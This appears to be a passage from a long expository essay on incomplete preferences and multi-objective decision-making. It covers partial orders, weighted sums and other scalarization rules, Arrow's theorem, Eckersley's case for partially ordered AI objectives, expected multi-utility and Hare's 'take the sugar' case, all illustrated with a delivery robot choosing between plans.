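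Like the energy-use criterion, the tolerance can make the robot's choices between pairs cyclic, so no scalar describes them. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the plans are X at (9.00, 1), Y at (8.93, 2) and Z at (8.86, 3). Between X and Y the robot picks Y, because their care scores are close enough and Y is faster. Between Y and Z it picks Z for the same reason. But between X and Z it picks X, because Z's care score is 0.14 lower. The robot can still choose when all three plans are available, because the rule compares each plan with the best care score on the list. It keeps X and Y and picks Y. If X then becomes unavailable, it switches to Z.

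With three values, the tolerance can lead to a much worse result. Suppose the owner ranks care first, speed second and quietness third. Plan L scores (9.00, 5, 8) and plan M scores (8.95, 7, 1). L is lexicographically best because its care score is higher. The rule keeps both plans at the first step, drops L at the second because M is much faster, and never compares their quietness. Razzaq and colleagues show that the loss on the third value can be arbitrarily large. M is a reasonable choice if the owner doesn't mind losing 0.05 points of care, but if the tolerance is there only because simulations are imprecise, the robot has given up L for no good reason.

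### Several rankings in place of one

A linear extension adds rankings that the partial order did not contain. One can avoid this by keeping several extensions and ranking one plan above another only when all of them agree. *Partially Ordered Sets* (Dushnik and Miller, 1941) proved that this method can reproduce any partial order exactly. If the partial order ranks X above Y, so does every extension. If it leaves the two unranked, one extension puts X higher and another puts Y higher, so they remain unranked.

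Two of the 12 extensions are enough to recover the robot's dominance ranking. Ranking by care gives A, B, D, C, and ranking by speed gives C, B, D, A. Both put B above D, which is the only pair they order the same way. Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of extensions needed to recover it. A total order has dimension 1, and the robot's dominance ranking has dimension 2.

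They also showed that every dimension occurs. Suppose a delivery can please Ann, Bob or Carol, and one plan ranks above another if it pleases everyone the other pleases and someone else too. Consider the three plans that please one customer each and the three that please two each. The plan for Ann alone is incomparable with the plan for Bob and Carol, so at least one ranking must put the Ann plan higher. At least one must also put the plan for Bob alone above the plan for Ann and Carol. No single ranking can do both, because it would have to put the Ann plan above the Bob and Carol plan, that plan above the Bob plan, the Bob plan above the Ann and Carol plan, and that plan above the Ann plan, which is a cycle. The same argument applies to any two customers, so each customer needs a separate ranking. The same construction with $n$ customers needs $n$ rankings.

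For a finite list, each ranking consistent with a partial order can be written as a column of numbers, so any partial order is equivalent to a set of value vectors compared by dominance. A robot that knew only its owner's ranking, and nothing about care or speed, could construct such vectors, although the numbers need not measure anything the owner would recognise. A single column can preserve every ranking in a partial order, but a higher score does not guarantee that the order ranks one plan above the other. For example, the total of care and speed gives B a higher score than both D and A. The original order ranks B above D but not above A, and the totals alone do not show this difference.

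Finding the smallest set of rankings can be very hard. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study machines that learn from people who may call two options incomparable. They point out that the smallest number of scores per option that could explain a person's answers is the dimension of that person's partial order. Deciding whether three scores are enough is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. They avoid the problem by assuming that the designer already knows the number of objectives.

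### Answers that no ranking can fit

A partial order has no cycles by definition, but an owner's answers may contain them. If the owner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no total order can keep all three answers. If every answer is a strict preference and there are no cycles, some total order keeps them all. The answers need not be transitive, because the robot can first add the preferences that transitivity implies and then extend the resulting partial order to a total order.

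Answers of "equally good" need a more careful condition, from the economist Kotaro Suzumura. A set of answers is consistent in his sense if it contains no cycle in which each plan is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof that a set of answers extends to a complete ranking, with ties allowed and every strict preference preserved, if and only if it is consistent.

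Suppose the owner says A and B are equally good and B and C are equally good, but has not compared A with C. These answers are consistent, and any complete ranking that keeps them must also tie A with C. If the owner then says C is better than A, the answers become inconsistent, so no complete ranking can keep all three.

Sensible answers can produce this kind of inconsistency. Fishburn gives the example of someone who likes black coffee and cannot tell a cup with no sugar from a cup with one grain, or one grain from two, and so on up to a thousand, but certainly prefers no sugar to a thousand grains. If a machine records each "no preference" as a tie, the thousand ties and the one strict preference form a cycle. Fishburn treats indifference as the absence of a strict preference, which may mean that the options are equal, that the person is unsure or that the options are incomparable. A machine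 that does the same leaves those pairs unranked, and it can then complete the order by ranking cups with fewer grains higher.

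## Choosing the weights or priorities that complete the order

A designer who wants a complete ranking needs a rule that can rank any list of plans, because the robot will face new plans every day. Designers therefore rarely fill in the ranking pair by pair. The rule may rank plans lexicographically or turn each value vector into a single number (scalarization). The usual choice is a weighted sum.

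Sometimes a market supplies the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the current prices per kilo. Where there is no market, public bodies estimate a price. Eckersley mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency, which bases the money value of a statistical life on what people will pay to avoid risks. The owner of a delivery robot has no such figure, and will probably try a weight, watch what the robot does and then change the weight if necessary.

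### What the weight decides

Let $w$ be the weight on care and $1-w$ the weight on speed. A plan's score is then

$$w \times \text{care} + (1-w) \times \text{speed}.$$

This gives A a score of $2+7w$, B a score of 6, C a score of $8-5w$ and D a score of 5. C wins if $w$ is below 0.4, B wins between 0.4 and 4/7 (about 0.57), and A wins above that. D never wins, because B always scores one point more. The owner therefore doesn't need to know the weight precisely. An owner who is sure it lies between 0.45 and 0.55 can give the robot plan B.

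The owner said earlier that C is better than A and A is better than B. C beats A only if $w$ is below 0.5, and A beats B only if $w$ is above 4/7, so no weight fits both answers. The answers are still consistent with each other. This owner prefers a delivery that is very good in one respect to a compromise, and a weighted sum of these scores cannot represent that preference.

### A plan that no weight picks

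Suppose the robot has a fifth plan, E, which scores 7 on care and 4 on speed. None of the other four dominates it. Its weighted score is $4+3w$, which is higher than B's only if $w$ is above 2/3 and higher than A's only if $w$ is below 1/2. No weight meets both conditions, so E never has the highest score.

One reason to think E should lose is that a random choice between A and B can beat it on average. If the robot picks A with probability one third and B with probability two thirds, its average care is 7, the same as E's, and its average speed is about 4.67, which is faster. In any finite list, if no set of positive weights ranks a plan first or tied for first, some random mix of the others dominates it on average. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, point out that comparing options two at a time can fail to reveal this. They give an example of three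 options with average results of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average of (0.25, 0.5), which does. Their learning algorithm discards options that are dominated by such mixes.

Whether the robot should discard E depends on whether the owner cares about averages. The mix averages (7, 4.67), but each delivery scores either (9, 2) or (6, 6). If a customer needs at least 7 for care and at least 4 for speed, E succeeds every time and the mix never does. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, draw the same distinction with commuters. One has a monthly travel budget and must be on time on most days, so averages matter. Another cannot be late on any day. Roijers and colleagues add that tossing a coin may be unethical in some settings, such as choosing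 a patient's treatment.

### Rules other than weighted sums

The worst-value rule, which judges each plan by its lower score, still picks B, since E's lower score is only 4. One small defect is that the rule ties (6, 6) with (6, 9), although the second dominates the first. Adding a tiny multiple of each plan's total to its lower score fixes this.

A more flexible version, the Tchebycheff rule, weights each plan's shortfalls from an ideal point and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest (again with a tiny correction for ties). With an ideal of (9, 8) and weights of 2/3 on care and 1/3 on speed, E falls short by 2 on care and 4 on speed, so both of its weighted shortfalls are 1.33. The largest weighted shortfall is 2 for A and B, 2.67 for D and 4 for C, so E wins. Roijers and colleagues report that every undominated plan wins under this rule for some choice of weights,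 which is not true of weighted sums.

Other rules favour plans with extreme scores. If the robot squares the scores before adding them, with a weight of 0.44 on care, C gets 39.8, A gets 37.9, B gets 36 and D gets 25. This order matches the owner's ranking. So some formula can fit those answers, but the designer has to choose the formula's shape as well as its weights.

The formulas' results also depend on how the robot measures care and speed. The table shows which of the five plans wins under three rules, first with the original scores and then after two changes to the speed scale.

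| Rule | Original scores | Every speed score doubled | 10 added to every speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two values | B | C | B |
| Take the worse value | B | E | A |
| Multiply the two values | B | B | A |

Neither change affects which plan is faster. Multiplying the scores gives the same ranking whatever the units, but it requires a meaningful zero. Adding them doesn't require a zero, but someone has to choose the units. The worst-value rule requires both a zero and a choice of units, because it depends on whether 6 points of care is better or worse than 5 points of speed.

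When a planner adds up rewards step by step under a nonlinear rule, the best next step can depend on what the agent has already earned. Roijers and colleagues give an example with the worst-value rule. An agent has one step left and can earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), since a total of (7, 7) beats (3, 8). If it has already earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), since (5, 5) beats (9, 4). The agent therefore has to keep the whole value vector until the end of the plan and only then turn it into a number.

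### When each value supplies only a ranking

Perhaps the designer could avoid choosing units and weights by using only the order of the plans on each value. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1950 that this is much harder than it looks. Arrow was concerned with voters who rank policies or candidates, but one can put values in place of voters and plans in place of candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which for the robot would be:

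- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering.** It always produces a complete ranking, with ties allowed but no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto.** If X is ahead of Y on every value, the rule puts X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the rule ranks X and Y depends only on how the two compare on each value.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single value that always prevails, whatever the others are.

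With three or more plans, no rule satisfies all five. The proof for two values is short. Suppose X beats Y on care but loses on speed, and the rule puts X first. By independence, it must put X first whenever X and Y compare this way. Now add a third plan, Z, and suppose the order is X, Y, Z on care and Y, Z, X on speed. The rule puts X above Y, and it puts Y above Z because Y is better on both values. So it must put X above Z, which means care also overrides speed for this pair. Similar steps extend this to every pair, so care decides every comparison, and speed can at most break ties in care.

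If the rule had put Y first, speed would decide everything. Ranking X and Y as equal leads to a contradiction. Suppose the order is X, Z, Y on care and Y, X, Z on speed. The rule puts X above Z, because X is ahead on both, so it must also put Y, which is tied with X, above Z. The rule then follows speed over care for Y and Z, and by the same reasoning it must do so for X and Y, which were supposed to be equal. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the theorem as a description of dictatorship, the only kind of rule that satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions. Lexicographic order is a rule of this kind.

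### Which condition to give up

A designer who gives up the ban on cycles could use majority voting. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Arrow* on a benchmark that scores language models on accuracy, response time and length of output. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such a cycle in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that a rule which keeps Arrow's other conditions can produce a cycle through all the alternatives, which leaves no overall ranking.

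Giving up independence allows the designer to average each plan's positions. Among A, B, C and D, plan B is second on both values, while A is first on care and last on speed, so B has the better average. Adding two plans that A dominates, (8, 1) and (7, 0), pushes B down to fourth on care but doesn't change A's position on either value, so A overtakes B. A planner that generates many bad candidates could easily change its own choice this way. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

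They would rather give up the unrestricted domain, because measures such as accuracy and speed are related in systematic ways. If all the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure has a single peak and declines on either side, majority voting among an odd number of measures produces no cycles. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, which is encouraging, but most combinations lack the guarantee.

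The philosopher Susan Hurley had a more basic objection to this condition. She argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so the rule need not handle every possible ranking. This seems right for a fixed list of options, but related theorems need only one set of rankings, provided the rule treats pairs alike when they have the same pattern of wins and losses. A designer who uses only wins and losses will be tempted to write such a rule.

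For the delivery robot, it is best to give up the restriction to rankings. If A's speed rises from 2 to 5, A is still gentler and slower than B, but its total rises from 11 to 14 and overtakes B's 12. A rule that adds scores therefore violates independence as stated above. Its comparison of A and B still doesn't depend on any other plan, though, which is most of independence's appeal.

But scores help only if they are comparable. Sen showed that Arrow's problem returns if each voter's scores have their own arbitrary unit and zero. The table above shows why: each of the three rules changes its choice under at least one of the two rescalings. To make care and speed comparable, somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Arrow's theorem shows that a designer who avoids this judgement can get a complete ranking from the separate rankings only by letting one value prevail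 or accepting one of the other drawbacks, so it is not an argument against weights.

A designer who cannot make the judgement can give up completeness and use the dominance rule, which satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. But this rule ranks one plan above another only if it is at least as good on every value, so the more values the owner adds, the fewer pairs the robot can rank.

### Should high-stakes systems have a complete ranking?

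In a 2017 poster and a 2019 paper, Eckersley argues that AI systems that make decisions about human lives, such as allocating medical care or controlling weapons, should leave gaps in their orderings on purpose. Eckersley relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others, rather than on Arrow's theorem, whose assumptions may not apply to AI systems. The simplest of Arrhenius's theorems starts from four conditions that many people find hard to reject. The population sizes and welfare levels below are only illustrative.

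1. Start with P, a thousand people with excellent lives, at welfare level 100. Make all of them slightly better off and add a million people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. The result, Q, is no worse than P, because everyone already there has gained and the new lives are worth living.
2. Replace Q with R, in which the same number of people all live at level 2. If the added group was large enough, R is at least as good as Q, because it is equal and most people are better off.
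3. Raise everyone in R to level 3. The result, S, is better than R.
4. Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are all barely worth living. If P is such a population, P is at least as good as S.

The first three steps imply that S is better than P, but the fourth implies that it isn't, so a complete ranking must violate at least one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept that the fourth is false, but Eckersley argues that it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people disagree about it so deeply. A weighted sum of total and average welfare doesn't solve the problem either, because a weight that seems sensible for today's population could make the average practically irrelevant if the population became much larger.

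A partial order can leave some of the steps unranked, but leaving only one unranked is not enough. Suppose the system ranks everything except P and S. The first three steps then imply, by transitivity, that S is better than P, which violates the fourth condition. Eckersley's general proof uses the same reasoning to show that in any cycle of this kind, at least two of the conditions must be left uncertain. This is only a partial solution, because a system that cannot rank P and S avoids ranking S above P but still doesn't rank P as at least as good as S.

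Eckersley also proposes giving the system a probability distribution over total orders, so that it might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Every total order violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of $k$ steps, at least one must be $1/k$ or more.

The system could then choose the option most likely to be best, or ask a person when the lead is small. Choosing the option most likely to be best can give odd results. Suppose every weight $w$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be the right one for the delivery robot. A is then best with probability 43%, C with probability 40% and B with probability 17%, so the robot picks A. Yet B has a 57% chance of being better than A and a 60% chance of being better than C. If C becomes unavailable, the robot switches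 from A to B. Giving each plan a fixed score can't reproduce this switch, because a plan's chance of being best depends on which other plans are available.

Eckersley admits that the "largest difficulty" with a partially ordered objective is knowing how to act on it. One reply is that any system that acts has already settled how to act. Roijers and colleagues base their survey on a similar premise, that something turns a plan's value vector into a single number before anyone carries out the plan. This conversion may happen only in the user's head, "but it nonetheless occurs".

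The reply is right about outcomes. If two patients need the last hospital bed, one will not get it, whether or not the system could rank them. The reply is less convincing about numbers, since one choice is compatible with any scores that rank the chosen option highest. Eckersley accepts that every decision rule will sometimes violate the conditions, even by doing nothing, but expects a system with uncertain objectives not to sacrifice the same principle every time. That is an advantage if nobody knows which principle to sacrifice. But the system may also treat two patients in identical circumstances differently, which a hospital could find hard to defend.

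### Choosing the weights after planning

A designer can also put off choosing the weights. The planner first works out the undominated plans, and a person chooses from them later. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for this. In one, the weights will only be known later. A transport authority might have to trade delays against pollution permits whose price changes daily, and replanning the whole network every day could take too long. In the other, nobody can state the weights. Economists could estimate the value of a beautiful view from the fall in house prices when a railway blocks it, but the people deciding on the railway may find it easier to compare actual routes than to price the view in advance. Rădulescu and colleagues make the same case for a seriously ill patient who has to weigh the chance of a cure against side effects.

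Which plans the robot must keep depends on how the owner will choose. If the owner will name a weight, the robot needs only A, B and C. If the owner may rank plans in any way that favors more care and more speed, the robot should also show E. If the owner cares only about averages and will accept a random mix, the robot can again drop E, since a mix of A and B dominates it. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in a standard class of problems about long-run averages, any rule that always rewards improvement has an optimum that mixes no more plans than there are values.

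Sometimes the agent must start before it knows the weights. In *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, Yang (2026) considers a depot that must reserve loading bays before customers say how much they value speed, fuel and careful handling. The depot loses nothing if the reserved bays still allow every plan that would be the single best choice under some weights. It can ignore plans like E, provided that customers use weighted sums. However, checking whether a set of bays is sufficient can be intractable when the network of routes is large.

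Delaying the choice of weights doesn't always remove scalars from the planning. Luo and Pappas note that most methods only approximate the set of undominated plans, by solving the problem repeatedly with different weighted sums. The person choosing a plan can ignore those sums. The set can also become too large for anyone to read, with many plans that differ by negligible amounts. One remedy, described by Roijers and colleagues, is to keep a smaller set such that, for every plan left out, some remaining plan is at most slightly worse on any value.

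## Comparing plans whose outcomes are uncertain

So far, each plan has had one predicted result. But a bridge may be closed or a driver may fall ill, so a planner often has to consider several possible outcomes of one plan, each with its own probability. Decision theorists call such a plan a gamble or a lottery.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot would rather have a parcel arrive today than tomorrow, and would rather have it arrive tomorrow than get lost. The robot can deliver the parcel itself, in which case it will certainly arrive tomorrow, or give it to a courier who is equally likely to deliver it today or lose it. The table shows two sets of scores that both fit the owner's ranking. A plan's expected score is the sum of its outcomes' scores, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

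| | Today | Tomorrow | Lost | Expected score of driving | Expected score of the courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scoring | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Second scoring | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Driving is the better plan under the first scoring and the courier is better under the second, although both scorings put the outcomes in the same order. Scores are ordinal if only their order means anything, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between them matter too. The owner's ranking of outcomes is ordinal, so the robot can't determine from it whether to use the courier.

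The commenter who replied to Byrnes was right that a total order of plans is enough for choosing one. But when outcomes are uncertain, a total order of outcomes no longer gives the robot a total order of plans. The owner can't write out a ranking of all the plans either, because even three outcomes can have infinitely many combinations of probabilities.

The order of the outcomes is enough to rank some gambles. A courier who delivers today 60% of the time and otherwise loses the parcel is better than one who delivers today 50% of the time and otherwise loses it, whatever the scores. This is an example of stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a chance of a result at least that good, and for some outcome it has a higher chance. This rule doesn't rank driving against the 50% courier, because the courier has a better chance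 of delivering today but a worse chance of delivering by tomorrow. So a total order of outcomes gives only a partial order of gambles.

The robot could also judge each plan by its worst possible outcome, which requires only an order. But Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the worst possible outcome is often the same for every available action. Any plan might lose the parcel, so on most days the rule would not help the robot choose.

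### Where cardinal scores come from

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal scores from a ranking of gambles. Write $p \succsim q$ when gamble $p$ is at least as good as gamble $q$. Textbooks usually state their conditions as four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$ (or both, if they are equally good).
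- **Transitivity.** If $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- **Continuity.** If $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some mix of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$ and some other mix is worse.
- **Independence.** $p \succsim q$ exactly when a mix of $p$ with any third gamble is at least as good as the same mix of $q$ with that gamble.

We can see what each axiom contributes by scoring "today" 10 and "lost" 0, then asking the owner to compare driving with couriers of varying reliability. Completeness means that the owner can compare every courier with driving. Continuity means that at some level of reliability, the courier and driving are equally good. If that level is 60%, "tomorrow" scores 6.

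Independence allows the robot to use this answer inside more complicated plans. If a plan has equal chances of delivery today and tomorrow, the robot can replace "tomorrow" with its equivalent, a 60% chance of "today" and a 40% chance of loss. The plan is therefore as good as one with an 80% chance of delivery today and a 20% chance of loss. The robot can reduce any plan in this way to a single probability of delivery today, with the parcel otherwise lost, and a higher probability is better. Transitivity then allows it to rank the original plans by these probabilities.

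The result is a utility function $u$, which gives every outcome a score such that

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, so scores of 20, 12 and 0 would represent the same preferences as 10, 6 and 0, but scores of 10, 4 and 0 would not. The numbers again come from a ranking, but here the relative sizes of the gaps between them also matter, because they reflect which risks the owner would accept. A planner can use these three stored numbers to rank infinitely many gambles.

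Without completeness, the owner might have no verdict on couriers between 40% and 60% reliable, and then no single score for "tomorrow" would be correct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about this axiom, and allowed that it might be more realistic to suppose that people sometimes can neither say which of two options they prefer nor say that the two are equally desirable. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann went further. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and found it hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) quotes the passage.

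Bales and colleagues add that a finite mind could not maintain coherent preferences over infinitely many possibilities. This argument is less convincing for a robot that can calculate its preferences from a few stored scores. The harder question is whether the owner has any basis for choosing those scores.

### Several utility functions

Suppose the owner prefers driving to any courier who is less than 40% reliable, prefers any courier who is more than 60% reliable to driving, and has no preference in between. Aumann dropped completeness and showed that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function under which any gamble the owner prefers to another has the higher expected score. In this example, scores of 10, 5 and 0 meet that condition.

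But the function doesn't preserve the gaps in the owner's preferences. A 55% courier has an expected score of 5.5 and driving has 5, although the owner has no preference between the two. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) distinguishes a function like this one, which agrees with a preference order only "one way", from a set of functions that represents the order exactly.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists for any preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms, given a technical condition that every finite list of outcomes meets. If $U$ is the set, then

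$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)\quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

This is expected multi-utility. Two functions are enough to represent the owner's preferences, $u_1$ with scores of 10, 6 and 0 and $u_2$ with scores of 10, 4 and 0. Driving scores 6 under $u_1$ and 4 under $u_2$. A courier who is 70% reliable has an expected score of 7 under both functions, so the courier is better than driving. At 30%, the expected score is 3 under both, so driving is better. At 50%, it is 5, which is less than driving under $u_1$ and more under $u_2$, so the two plans are incomparable. They remain incomparable if the courier's reliability rises to 55%, as one would expect of incomparable options. Adding the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$, with scores of 10, 5 and 0, to the set $U$ would make no difference, because if $u_1$ and $u_2$ rank two gambles the same way, their average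 does too.

Value vectors fit the same pattern if each value serves as a utility function. The planner averages each value separately over the possible outcomes and then compares the averages by dominance. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, apply this to an oil prospector who can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. On expected profit alone, the best policy is to test and then drill unless the result looks hopeless. When they score environmental damage separately, with lower numbers being better, four policies are undominated:

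| Policy | Expected profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then drill unless the result looks hopeless | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, then drill only on the most promising result | 11 | 12.78 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The prospector needs a cardinal scale for profit and another for damage, because otherwise the averages would be meaningless. But nobody has to decide how much profit would make up for a given amount of damage. Uncertainty is therefore a stronger reason to use numbers than to combine them into a single number.

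### Completing the order without losing the probabilities

If the owner does want a complete ranking of gambles, the robot can choose one utility function from the set, or average several. The function with scores of 10, 5 and 0 keeps all the owner's preferences and fills the gaps. (Choosing $u_1$ alone would turn one preference into a tie, because a courier who is exactly 60% reliable scores the same as driving under $u_1$ and more under $u_2$.)

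Szpilrajn's theorem allows many other ways to complete the order, but some of them treat probabilities strangely. Suppose a storm has a 50% chance of destroying the parcel before either plan starts. Driving then delivers the parcel tomorrow half the time, and the 50% courier delivers it today a quarter of the time. The storm halves both expected scores under every function in the set, so the two plans are still incomparable. A linear extension could therefore rank driving above the courier when there is no risk of a storm and below it when there is, without contradicting anything the owner has said.

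A robot with this ranking would switch to the courier because of a storm that gives it no reason to switch. If the storm destroys the parcel, the choice of plan makes no difference, and if it doesn't, the robot faces the original choice. Independence rules out such switches, and any ranking by a single utility function satisfies independence. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s that people do sometimes choose this way, and people still disagree about whether it is irrational. But an owner who wants to avoid such switches can't fill the gaps pair by pair without checking that the answers are consistent with each other.

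### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far the owner has known how reliable the courier is but not how bad a late parcel would be. In a 1986 paper, the economist Truman Bewley considered the opposite case, in which the utility function is settled but the probabilities are not. The agent has a set of probability distributions and prefers one plan to another only if the first plan has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

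Suppose the scores are known to be 10, 6 and 0, but the courier is new and could be anywhere from 50% to 70% reliable. The courier's expected score is then between 5 and 7, and driving scores 6, so neither plan ranks above the other. Bewley also assumed inertia, which applies the rule of keeping the default to gambles.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the two kinds of gap indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. They look the same in a ranking but call for different remedies. The owner could narrow the range of probabilities by watching the courier for a month, but still wouldn't know how much a day's delay matters.

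If both the probabilities and the utilities are unsettled, the natural rule is to rank one plan above another only when it has the higher expected utility under every acceptable pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. Nau shows that dropping completeness from the standard axioms isn't enough to produce this rule. The remaining axioms also allow utility functions that score the same outcome differently in different circumstances, for example by treating a late parcel as worse when it rains. To get a representation without such functions, Nau has to strengthen one of the other axioms.

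### Should the robot take the improved box?

The philosopher Caspar Hare found a case in which two reasonable ways of handling incomparable outcomes disagree. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) starts from two options that the chooser cannot rank, even after a slight improvement to one of them. Let these be the robot's old plans, A at (9, 2) and B at (6, 6), where the first number is care and the second is speed. A fair coin toss decided which plan's instructions went into a box on the left and which went into a box on the right. The robot has to choose a box without looking inside, and then carry out the plan it finds.

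Somebody now tapes a bus-lane permit to the left box, which adds one point of speed to whichever plan is inside.

| | Left box, with permit | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ (9, 3) | B (6, 6) |
| Tails | B+ (6, 7) | A (9, 2) |

Whichever way the coin landed, the two plans are incomparable, because one is gentler and the other is faster. But the left box offers an even chance of A+ or B+, while the right box offers an even chance of A or B, so the left box stochastically dominates the right one.

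Bales and colleagues hold that the robot may take either box. Under their principle, Competitiveness, an action is permissible if its result is no worse than that of any alternative, however things turn out. Taking the right box meets this condition. The robot also knows in advance that it would not prefer the left box if it could see inside both.

Hare leans towards prospectism, which requires the robot to take the left box. Prospectism permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one utility function that completes the agent's preferences. Any such function assigns A+ a higher utility than A and B+ a higher utility than B, so the left box always has the higher expected utility.

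Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also argue for the left box. They deny that one may always adopt the attitude one would have with full information. For example, suppose both boxes contained A and a coin decided which one got the permit. A robot that didn't know where the permit was should regard the boxes as equally good, even though it would not if it knew.

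They also show that a stronger principle leads to a cycle. Bales and colleagues find it plausible that an action is required if its result is never worse than the alternative's and sometimes better, although their case against prospectism doesn't depend on this. Suppose a die decides what three boxes contain:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box X | A+ | B | A |
| Box Y | A | A+ | B |
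| Box Z | B | A | A+ |

X is better than Y on a 1 or 2 and incomparable with it otherwise, so the principle requires the robot to choose X over Y. For the same reason, it requires choosing Y over Z and Z over X. But all three boxes offer the same chances of the same plans.

Francis and Gustafsson have a reply to anyone who still insists that it matters which plan goes with which side of the coin. They add a third outcome that is worse than both A and B in every respect, such as a lost parcel. Write (A, B, lost) for a gamble that gives A on a die roll of 1 or 2, B on a 3 or 4, and a lost parcel on a 5 or 6. Since A is plainly better than a lost parcel, ordinary reasoning about chances applies to those two, and the robot should not mind if they change places. So (A, B, lost) is as good as (lost, B, A). By the same reasoning, the robot should not mind if B and the lost parcel then change places,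 which gives (B, lost, A), or if A and the lost parcel do so after that, which gives (B, A, lost). A and B have now changed places, while a 5 or 6 still gives a lost parcel. If the robot can ignore a case in which both gambles have the same result, it should not care which of A and B goes with which side of a coin.

The left box therefore seems the better choice, at least for a robot that makes many deliveries. Always taking the right box would give the same average care, 7.5, but an average speed of 4 instead of 5. A defender of Competitiveness can reply that for a single delivery the robot gets one plan, not an average, and has no reason to prefer the plan in the left box to the plan in the right one.

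### Does uncertainty count against incomplete preferences?

Someone who takes the left box can still accept a weaker principle called Negative Dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The left box meets this condition because A+ is better than A, even though the same toss would never produce both results.

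But Negative Dominance conflicts with averaging. Suppose the robot can carry out B, at (6, 6), or toss a coin between A, at (9, 2), and C, at (3, 8). The toss averages (6, 5), so B is better on average because it is just as gentle and faster. But B is incomparable with both A and C, so by Negative Dominance it cannot be better than the toss.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows that rejecting averages across several values doesn't remove the conflict. Mira collects matchsticks and marbles. She can trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. She doesn't prefer either trade to keeping her collection, or keeping her collection to either trade. If a coin toss decides which trade she makes, she gains one of each on average. Lederman at first thought it obvious that she need not prefer the coin toss to keeping her collection, since she doesn't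 prefer either trade to keeping it.

But Lederman then derives a preference for the toss by averaging one good at a time. We write each result as (change in matchsticks, change in marbles) and assume Mira is neutral about risk.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good to her as no change, and the same is true of marbles.
2. By independence, a four-sided die with results (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as no change.
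3. Improve two of the results by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). The die now gives (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4), and Mira should prefer it to no change.
4. The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The results (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). By independence, the improved die is as good as a coin toss between these two averages, which is the toss between the two trades.

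So Mira should prefer the toss to what she has, which contradicts Negative Dominance. She could give up Negative Dominance, as anyone who accepts expected multi-utility must in this case. She could instead give up independence, and Lederman constructs a consistent theory that does so. The remaining option is to conclude that her preferences should have been complete.

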